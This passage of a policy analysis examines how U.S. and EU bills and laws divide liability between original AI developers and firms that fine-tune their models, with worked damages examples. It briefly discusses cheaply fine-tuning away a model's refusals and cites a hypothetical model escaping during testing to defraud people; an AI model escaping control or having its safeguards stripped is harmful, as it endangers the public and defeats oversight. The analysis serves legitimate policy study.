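Joint and several liability makes jury mistakes more expensive for careful developers. A developer that took the $3 million precaution should owe nothing in a negligence case. But if there is a 5% chance that a jury will wrongly find it 20% at fault after an attack, it would pay an average of $6 million per attack under separate shares and about $30 million under joint and several liability. Andrew Ng's worry about a jury second-guessing safeguards years later therefore applies much more strongly in California than in Texas. A legislature could reduce the problem by defining reasonable care more precisely, which would also help the developer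 under separate shares.

### Two models of developers and specialists

These calculations treat each company's precautions as independent, but a developer may do less if it expects the fine-tuner to do more. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) offers a way to analyze this, using a model with a general-purpose developer and a specialist, such as a legal-software company, that adapts the developer's technology. The two first bargain over how to share the revenue. Then the developer improves the technology to some level, and the specialist improves it further and sells it.

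A simple version shows how it works. Let *s* be the developer's share of the revenue. The developer raises performance by *x* at a cost of *ax*², the specialist adds *z* at a cost of *bz*², and the revenue equals *x* + *z*. Each company invests until another unit costs it as much as its share of the extra revenue, so

*x* = *s*/2*a* and *z* = (1 − *s*)/2*b*.

Each company therefore invests more when it keeps more of the revenue. The main result in *Fine-Tuning Games* is that, for a broad class of costs and revenues, both companies contribute under a range of revenue splits where neither could do better without making the other worse off. A specialist may prefer to give up some revenue. If improving the model costs the specialist four times as much as it costs the developer (*b* = 4*a*), the specialist earns most in this version of the game when the developer gets 3/7 of the revenue, because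 the developer then does more of the work. With several specialists, each may contribute, use the technology without improving it, or stay away.

That model leaves out harm, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari added safety in a 2025 paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both. The developer then chooses how much to invest, the specialist adds to that investment, and the two share revenue that depends on both safety and performance. Their main finding is that a weak minimum that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe than no regulation would.

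An example with invented numbers, which ignores performance, shows why. Each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding *n* points costs either company *n*²/20, in millions of dollars. Without regulation, each adds 5 points, so the product reaches 10 and each company makes a profit of $3.75 million.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to score at least 8. This looks harmless, since the product already scores 10. But the developer can now add nothing, because the specialist has to reach 8 by itself. The developer collects half of $8 million and spends nothing, so it earns $4 million, up from $3.75 million. The specialist earns only $800,000, which is still better than leaving the market. Safety has dropped from 10 to 8. In the symbols above, a minimum *m* has this effect when

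*s*/4*a* + (1 − *s*)/2*b* < *m* < *s*/2*a* + (1 − *s*)/2*b*,

provided that the specialist can still make a profit. Here that means any minimum between 7.5 and 10. Below 7.5, the developer earns more by continuing to invest.

The other finding is that well-placed rules on both companies can leave both better off. If the regulator required 6 points from the developer and 12 from the finished product, each company would add 6 and earn $4.2 million. Each had wanted the other to invest more, and the rules would commit both to doing so.

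The result depends on the strong assumptions that the developer gets a share of the specialist's revenue and correctly predicts how the specialist will respond, that customers pay more for safety, and that the specialist obeys the regulator. These assumptions fit a developer that sells fine-tuning or access through its own service reasonably well, but they fit the invented case poorly, because that developer gave its weights away. With *s* = 0, the developer in this version invests nothing in safety even without regulation, so a rule on fine-tuners can't make it invest less. Real developers of open models have other reasons to care about safety, including their reputations and the risk of lawsuits. A minimum standard also isn't the same as damages. Still, a rule that makes only the last modifier pay would similarly tempt a developer to leave safety to whoever comes next.

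### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also favor starting with the original developer, but because of practical difficulties. They consider EU and UK regulation, so they ask who should have duties before anyone is hurt, and they compare three options.

Regulators could put duties directly on the people who fine-tune models, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities or reporting incidents. But there are a great many fine-tuners, and they may know too little about the base model to find problems. Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, which allows customers to modify them, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of those customers modify the models, but a regulator would have to find out which ones do.

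Regulators could instead require original developers to reduce the risks of modification by adding safeguards or limiting what others may change. There are far fewer original developers than fine-tuners, and the developers have more money. But they can't predict every modification and may become too restrictive, and a regulator may have no power over a fine-tuner when the developer's precautions fail.

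The remaining option is to add no duties and instead clarify how tort law applies to fine-tuners or publish voluntary guidance. This keeps the rules narrow but may not reduce the risks enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance now and that any regulation of original developers include some duty to reduce the risks from modification. They also recommend that governments monitor fine-tuners and prepare targeted rules for those who "retain the ability to increase risk to an unacceptable level".

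Putting most of the preventive work on original developers makes sense for regulation because there are few of them. That matters less to a court dividing damages, since the judge is considering one fine-tuner rather than 18,000 and can look at what that firm knew and did. Original developers can therefore be responsible for most of the preventive work without also having to pay for a rich fine-tuner's mistakes.

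### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, poor warnings, or broken promises about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable for defects that made the product unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in foreseeable ways.

The Act would treat a deployer, a business that uses or operates an AI system, as a developer if it made a "substantial modification" to the system or intentionally misused it. The original developer would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused by" a substantial modification. If the base model's ability to attack networks contributed to the loss, the small firm's fine-tune was not the sole cause, so the exemption would not apply. The exemption would not cover negligence claims either.

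The division of liability depends heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee posted defines it as a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control, and that changes the product's purpose, function, design or use. This definition works poorly for open-weight models. The Apache license authorizes people to modify the model, so on a literal reading nobody who fine-tunes under it makes a substantial modification, no matter how drastic the change. Llama's license bans the deliberate removal of safety measures, but developers anticipate that somebody will remove them. A small firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model could therefore argue that it never became a developer, which would leave the original developer with the claim.

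A court could avoid this result by deciding that a general permission to modify doesn't authorize a particular dangerous change. The Act's definition of a developer also includes anyone who "produces" a system, which might cover a firm that publishes its own version. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary says simply that deployers count as developers if they substantially modify a system, so a senator who read only that would reasonably expect the Act to cover most serious fine-tuners.

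The clause on dividing the loss has a similar problem. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss, whereas separate liability limits each to a portion. Congress would be leaving a judge to choose between these readings. In the invented case, the victim would collect $600 million under the first and $122 million under the second.

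The Act is clearer about cases where the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer can then owe whatever the developer would have owed. An American company that deploys a Chinese open-weight model could therefore have to pay for the Chinese developer's carelessness as well as its own. The Act would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. When a solvent developer is in court and the deployer neither modified nor misused the system, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case if it asks.

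A deployer that pays in the developer's place can seek repayment from the developer. The Act doesn't give a developer the same right against a deployer, so a developer that had paid the small firm's share would have to rely on state law. This hardly matters when the deployer is a firm worth $2 million, but it could matter a great deal when the deployer is a bank.

### Proposals from 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 takes a similar approach. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), it would treat deployers who substantially modify a system as developers, and apply joint and several liability when the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. If the clause works as Stone describes, the original developer in the invented case would pay $598 million.

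A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, is easier to follow than the AI LEAD Act on this point. The victim could collect the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer that was at fault, and those companies would then dispute how much each had contributed. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. In a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of the most powerful systems when those systems cause catastrophic harm, on the ground that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. This is a good argument when the evidence concerns how the developer trained and tested its model, but it is weaker when the important evidence is the data a small firm used to fine-tune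 the model, which the developer has never seen.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes its purpose as clarifying developers' liability when their agents cause harm and making it easier for third parties to sue, and Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes it similarly. The first difficulty with modified models is whether an agent that a fine-tuner builds from downloaded weights is still the original developer's agent. Making it easier to sue also doesn't decide who covers a bankrupt fine-tuner's share of the damages. If Congress left that to the states, a Californian victim could collect almost five times as much as a Texan one for the same attack.

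Congress will probably return to the subject soon. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability.

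### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has already enacted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. National law then governs what the companies can recover from one another. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. If the product was defective and an attacker was 30% responsible, the companies would still owe the victim that 30%.

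A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. It can escape liability for defects in parts that its modification didn't affect. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. As in the AI LEAD Act, the original developer's foresight can help the fine-tuner. A developer that tested its model with the refusals removed has foreseen their removal, and the small firm could cite that test to argue that its change was not substantial. The victim could answer that the firm is a manufacturer anyway, because it developed its version and published it under its own name.

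The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that publishes a model for research would usually be exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. A firm that spends $150 million on a model and gives away the weights to attract customers to its paid service would have trouble arguing that the release is non-commercial. If its license bans certain uses, the model may not count as open-source either.

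The original victim would gain little from this, because only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A retailer that lost $600 million in sales would have to use national negligence law. Hospital patients injured by the attack could claim, though perhaps under two different laws. If the developer published the base model in October 2026 and the small firm published its version in 2027, the new directive would apply to the firm, but the 1985 directive would apply to the developer, and lawyers still disagree about whether the 1985 directive covers software.

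## Safe harbors that end responsibility after modification

A safe harbor can excuse the original developer from all responsibility if a stated condition holds, whereas dividing a loss between the developer and the fine-tuner assumes that the developer still owes something. The condition might concern how much the fine-tuner spent, a substantial change to the weights, the removal of safeguards, a crime by someone else, or the developer's own good conduct.

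The hypothetical case could meet every condition except the first. But few of the safe harbors drafted so far would clearly defeat the victim's claim against the developer, and the one OpenAI backed would protect the developer only if the damage had been greater.

### Spending and changes to the weights

A threshold based on computing or spending is the easiest condition to check. SB 1047 used one to pass duties to large fine-tuners, and the small firm's project fell far below it. Such a threshold is also expensive to abuse. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a developer trying to escape responsibility through a sham fine-tune would have to spend at least $30 million on computing, five times the $6 million of expected harm in the earlier example. But spending is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals costs so little.

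Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump administration, drafted a federal statute that bases developer status on changes to a model's weights instead. Under his *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights" of an existing model becomes a developer of the result. The small firm would qualify regardless of how much it spent. It would take on almost no obligations, however, because the duty to publish a plan for catastrophic risks applies only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on research over three years.

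The draft doesn't release the original developer from responsibility, because it is still the developer of the base model. Courts would consider how it had distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. The original developer had neither over the attacker's copy, which would help it before a jury. But the draft creates no defense or presumption either way, and it doesn't change the burden of proof. The victim could still argue that publishing the weights was careless.

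In April 2025, Ball had proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies under government oversight certify companies that volunteered, and that those companies be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post about the proposal, a company would still have been liable if its model escaped during testing and started defrauding people. Later that year Ball changed his mind, arguing in *Be It Enacted*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that existing common law already makes AI companies accountable and would probably serve well for the next few years, though it might eventually need profound changes.

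The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's model bill come closer to ending the original developer's responsibility, but only for changes that the developer could not have anticipated. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would make a deployer liable as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change", but the bill's synopsis doesn't mention excusing the original developer.

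### Removal of safeguards

None of these texts ends responsibility simply because someone removed the safeguards. SB 1047 would instead have required developers to test for that kind of change.

This kind of cutoff would be easy to apply. An expert could give the same 500 harmful requests to the base model and to the firm's fine-tuned version. If the base model refused 490 of them and the firm's version refused 10, the fine-tuning explains the difference.

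A safe harbor that ends a developer's responsibility once someone removes a model's safeguards would reward developers for weak safeguards. A developer whose model's refusals could be removed for $200 would escape liability more often than one whose refusals cost $2 million to remove. The safe harbor would give developers a reason to train some refusals into a model, so that there was something to remove, but no reason to make them hard to remove.

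### Someone else's crime

Texas has a defense for misuse by other people. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system in a way that intentionally encourages suicide or crime. Since January 1, 2026, the attorney general has been able to seek up to $200,000 for each violation that the defendant can't cure. A defendant "may not be found liable" if another person used its system in one of these prohibited ways.

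This defense would hardly affect the invented case. The original developer never meant to encourage crime, so it would not need the defense, and the victim's negligence claim would go ahead because the defense applies only to the attorney general's lawsuits. The defense matters more if someone fine-tunes a general image model to make child sexual abuse images, since the attorney general could then pursue the fine-tuner but not the original developer.

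The wording is broader than that purpose requires. Read literally, it would excuse a company that built a chatbot to encourage suicide if someone else had also used it that way. A judge would probably avoid that reading. The same clause also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through adversarial testing, so developers have less reason to avoid looking for problems.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 20, 2026) could go much further. It urges Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The cyberattack was plainly unlawful, so the victim's claim would depend on what "penalize" means. If it covers only fines and civil penalties, the victim can still sue for damages. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*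 (2026), describes the recommendation as a bar on "imposing liability", which would leave the $600 million loss with the victim.

The framework would also let states keep enforcing their general laws against AI developers, and negligence law is among the most general. The victim would also argue that publishing the weights was the developer's own conduct. Tran (2026) calls the subject a "grey area" in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, and the law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear what the recommendation would preempt.

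Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible shield to the statutes that protect gun manufacturers. The main one, a federal law from 2005, blocks most lawsuits over criminals' use of guns. One exception covers a seller that supplies a gun to someone it has reason to know is dangerous. That exception would be hard to apply to a developer that publishes its weights for everyone.

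The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled plans to do so within a week. A broad version would remove much of existing liability law, which would conflict with Bessent and Sacks's argument that this law works better than new regulation.

Ending the original developer's responsibility when someone commits a crime also reverses the ordinary rule that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. The developer could still be liable if a hospital misused a modified model in good faith and injured a patient, but not if a criminal used the same model to attack the hospital.

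### The developer's own conduct

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on their tests. The protection would have covered harm caused by ordinary carelessness. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it in April. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called OpenAI's support a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

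The definition of critical harm was much the same as in the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act. The hypothetical attack did less than the minimum $1 billion of damage, so the shield would not have applied. But if the same model had run the attack by itself and done $1.2 billion of damage, the developer could have owed nothing. A victim who had lost $1.1 billion would have had to persuade the court that the loss was under $1 billion.

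SB 3444 did not mention modified copies. It required the developer's protocol to summarize how the developer tested for foreseeable critical harms, but it did not expressly require testing with the model's refusals removed. The developer could skip the protocol and the report if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A small firm that had not trained a frontier model would have had no shield, because the bill did not count it as a developer.

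Illinois bill SB3444 never left committee. Its deadline was extended three times before the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois legislators did pass another frontier AI bill, which requires yearly outside audits (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), is narrower. It would protect developers from liability for errors their products make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses them to serve a client. Developers would have to publish details of the product's training, tests and instructions, explain its known failures, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. A developer that acted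 recklessly would lose this protection. The Act would not help the developer in the invented case, because the attacker isn't serving clients as a licensed professional.

Suppose instead that the small firm had fine-tuned the model to read X-rays, and a doctor relied on a wrong reading. The firm could qualify for immunity by documenting its version, because the Act's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies a product. The original developer would have documented only the base model, and the Act doesn't make clear whether that would be enough for immunity. The doctor would still be responsible to the patient, and doctors usually carry malpractice insurance. This makes the RISE Act easier to defend than immunity that leaves nobody able to pay. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

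Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a March 2025 California bill, would have created a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage if a private body's certification of the model was in force when the injury happened. The attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. Only intentional misconduct would have defeated the defense.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "near total immunity" for deployers and users as well as developers. Its example was a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from that company or the software's developer. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for customers. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become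 a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his April 2025 proposal. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

The March text was unclear about modified copies. The defense required a certificate for the model "in question", and nobody had certified the firm's version. The victim would say that the model in question was the firm's version, while the developer would say that it was the base model.

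The committee replaced the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written for a July hearing, lists neither a defense nor a presumption. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using AI. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to set criteria for its designated auditors.

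In the hypothetical case, the developer could show the jury its audit, and the victim could ask whether the auditors had tested a version of the model without refusals. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh such evidence.

### Who proves the condition, and who is left to pay

Most of these texts don't specify who must prove that the condition is met. Courts usually expect a party claiming an exemption to prove that it applies, which makes sense here because the developer has the test records. If the victim had to prove that the developer skipped part of its safety protocol, the case might depend on documents the victim has never seen.

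| Text | Who probably has to prove the condition | Who could still have to pay the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Texas defense | Defendant, though the state must first overcome a presumption of reasonable care | Everyone, because the defense doesn't affect victims' own claims |
| SB 3444 | Developer, but the bill doesn't specify | Fine-tuner and attacker, if the harm is "critical" |
| RISE Act | Developer | The professional |
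| SB 813, March 2025 | Defendant | Only someone guilty of intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Developer proves certification, then the victim must rebut the presumption | Developer, if the victim succeeds |
| SB 813 as signed | Victim, as in any negligence case | Everyone at fault |

If a complete shield had applied in the invented case, the victim would have collected only the firm's $2 million.

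A legislature could prevent this by making the safe harbor depend on whether the fine-tuner can pay. This would reverse the AI LEAD Act's rule, which lets some deployers leave a case when the developer is solvent. The original developer would leave the case if a bank had done the fine-tuning but stay in it if the small firm had. That would protect victims, but a developer publishing its weights would not know whether the safe harbor would cover it.

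### Arranging for someone else to make the change

A developer could try to use a safe harbor by paying a company with no assets to remove the model's safeguards and publish the result. Ball's draft partly addresses this by counting anyone who chooses the objectives and "directs" fine-tuning as a developer. Under ordinary law, a court could also treat the company as the developer's agent. SB 3444's exclusion for intentional or reckless harm would probably have applied to this arrangement if the model was dangerous enough. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to others.

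These rules depend on some link between the developer and the fine-tuner, but a developer can get its safeguards removed without one. It could train in weak refusals and publish the weights with a guide to fine-tuning. Volunteers would then remove the refusals, as they did with gpt-oss, and no contract or payment would connect them to the developer. A court would have trouble distinguishing this from an honest release, because honest developers publish fine-tuning guides too.

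### Whether a clean end is worth it

The case for ending developers' responsibility at a clear point rests mostly on the effects of legal uncertainty. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability slows the use of AI in professional work. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* predicts that open-ended liability will make open-source communities retreat.

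Responsibility for modified models could be hard to insure. In California, the invented attack could cost the developer $598 million. If an insurer knew that the chance of such a judgment was 1%, a fair premium would be about $6 million, or 4% of what the model cost to train, which the developer could probably afford. But if the insurer knew only that the chance was between 0.1% and 10%, the fair premium could be anywhere from $600,000 to $60 million, and the insurer would probably quote a price near the top of that range or refuse coverage. An insurer can examine a base model but not versions that nobody has made yet. A rule that ended responsibility at the first fine-tune would solve this problem, and developers might then publish harmless models that they would otherwise keep private.

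A careful developer already has a defense to a negligence claim, so a safe harbor helps it only by preventing a mistaken verdict or sparing it the cost of a trial. A careless developer gains much more, because it escapes claims it should have lost. The California committee similarly warned that immunity would encourage a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

A cutoff based on changes to the weights or the removal of safeguards would also let the cheapest harmful changes end the developer's responsibility. If a firm that could never pay the damages spent $20,000 on such a change, it would end the liability of a developer that could pay. Criminals who want a model without refusals will usually look for a modified version, so the developer would remain liable mainly for copies that still refuse to help them. A developer that knew this when deciding whether to publish would have little financial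 reason to investigate what the model could do without refusals.

A conduct-based safe harbor could avoid much of this if it required the developer to test the model after hostile fine-tuning, have outsiders check the results, and keep the weights private if the tests went badly. A developer that did all this would probably win a negligence case anyway, but a safe harbor would let it win sooner and give an insurer something definite to check. None of the texts above sets those conditions.

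## How later frontier AI bills treat modification by others

While some legislators drafted safe harbors, others kept writing safety rules for the companies that train the largest models. These rules are narrower than SB 1047, which would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative caused a critical harm. The later bills rarely use the word "derivative". They mostly require developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, report serious incidents involving their own models and, in some versions, let outsiders check their work.

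| | Who has duties | Modified copies | What triggers a new report or review | New right for victims to sue the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Not mentioned, though a developer's own later changes count toward the computing threshold | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | No |
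| RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Includes some distilled models | Yearly review of the safety protocol | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (U.S. House, July 2026) | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties for two larger tiers | Only in emergency orders | Releasing a new model, or significantly changing how people can get or use an old one | No |

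A victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim under any of these texts.

### Disclosure instead of prevention

SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto of SB 1047, covers very large general-purpose models and defines anyone who trains one as a "frontier developer". According to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026), a "large" frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

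SB 53's main concept is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, calls the bill "light-touch". The bill required developers to explain whether and how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risks, but set no standard for how well they did so.

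The July text counted a model as deployed once a developer made it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment, and the developer has to publish a report on the model by then. SB 1047 would also have required the developer to test what happens when someone trains away the model's refusals. Under SB 53, a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that it tested only the finished model.

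Readers of the report would at least learn that the developer had skipped this test. The omission could embarrass a company with a reputation to protect, and a victim's lawyer could use it. But the report gives little protection if the developer publishes the weights the same day, because nobody outside the company has time to object.

SB 53 also lets developers decide when they have changed a model enough to need a new assessment. The July text only required them to describe how they make that decision. This requirement covered changes developers make to their own models, so someone else's modifications would not require the original developer to reassess anything.

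### Whether SB 53 answered the open-source objections

Wiener's statement presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, and nobody in the July analysis described the bill as a concession to open-source developers. According to the committee, the group's report concentrated on transparency, incident reporting and which developers to cover. The group wanted legislators to consider how much risk models add beyond that of older tools such as search engines. It mentioned modification mainly as a reason for disclosure, because information about a model's risks helps other companies in the supply chain decide what precautions to take.

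The committee asked developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but only for copies they owned and controlled. It explained that open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". The committee thus accepted the 2024 objection to kill switches before anyone had to raise it again. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that state officials must also consider the open-source community's views when they review which developers the law should cover.

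A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the July text's change from SB 1047 but wanted legislators to make clear that a model's original developer would not be liable for other people's fine-tuning or count as the developer of the modified version.

The coalition had a point, because the July amendments counted "any subsequent fine-tuning" toward the original training run's computation without specifying who did it. Suppose a company trained a model with 8×10^25 operations and strangers later fine-tuned it with another 3×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, so a literal reader could have argued that the strangers had pushed the company over the threshold. The enacted law counts only changes that "the developer applies", which protects the original developer from that argument.

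The coalition also asked for a law based on a model's danger instead of its developer's size, because small companies can build risky models too. Such a law could reach the small firm in the invented case without making the original developer answer for the firm's work. But somebody would have to find the dangerous fine-tunes among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, and the coalition didn't explain how.

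Legislators postponed that problem. In the July text, they acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". If the attorney general concluded that this was happening, he could send legislators a proposal, but he could not extend the law to smaller companies himself.

SB 53 met the main open-source objection, that developers would answer for other people's changes, mostly by dropping the duty to prevent harm. Wiener and the committee did not give this objection as their reason. Newsom's veto message and the expert group's report explain the change at least as well, since neither called for a duty covering derivatives. The California Assembly's September analysis still listed some trade associations as opposed unless legislators amended the bill, but cautioned that they might not have had time to react to the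 latest changes.

### New York and Illinois

The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act banned risky releases and also counted some models made by distillation as frontier models, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. SB 1047's definition of a derivative did not mention this kind of copying. An ordinary fine-tune was not distillation, however, and did not make the fine-tuner a large developer under the RAISE Act.

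Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the liability standard in New York's RAISE Act as narrower than SB 53's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The wording is narrower, but the two definitions of harm served different purposes. The RAISE Act's definition determined which models a developer could not release, while SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" mainly determines what a developer has to write about and report. A developer could therefore face more serious consequences under the RAISE Act despite its narrower definition.

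The version that New York adopted after Governor Hochul's negotiations largely follows SB 53. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but drops the ban on release, so the test for intervening actors matters little. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois bill SB 315 requires yearly outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws. An audit can establish whether a developer followed its own plan, but it won't help with modified copies unless the plan covers them.

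### The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace much of this state legislation with a federal system. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but its definitions are less clear about that limit.

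A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large project into two. If it trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with 2×10^25, the total would be 1.1×10^26 and the model would qualify.

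The clause is harder to apply when one company trains the base model and another modifies it. The phrase "the developer applies" limits whose modifications count, but it doesn't clearly limit whose original training run counts. In the invented case, the base model took 1.5×10^26 operations and the small firm added 2×10^22. If the original run counts toward the firm's version, that version is a frontier model, and someone could argue that the firm trained it.

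The definition of a frontier developer suggests the opposite, because it covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. The natural reading is that the entity must use that much computing itself. The small firm used one five-thousandth of that amount, so it would not be a frontier developer. The enacted SB 53 is clearer, because it requires the person to have used, or intend to use, at least that much computing to train the model.

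The summary from Trahan's office makes the federal text look broader than it is. It describes a frontier developer as any entity that trained "such a model" and omits the phrase about modifications the developer applies, so a fine-tuner who relied on it could reasonably worry about being covered. A judge would probably prefer the narrower reading, which fits Franklin's description and the bill's instruction that officials set thresholds to exclude developers who don't present catastrophic risks.

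Under the narrower reading, a fine-tuner would have no duties until it had spent more than $100 million, at $1 per 10^18 operations, compared with $30 million under SB 1047. The $40 million fine-tune that would have made its maker a developer under SB 1047 would create no duties under the FRONTIER Act. Also, if one company trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and another added 2×10^25, neither would be a frontier developer, although a single company doing all the work would be.

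### What the revenue and spending thresholds do

The bill has three tiers, and a developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified release, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk plan, hire a yearly auditor, register |
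| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed verifier assess whether its precautions are adequate |

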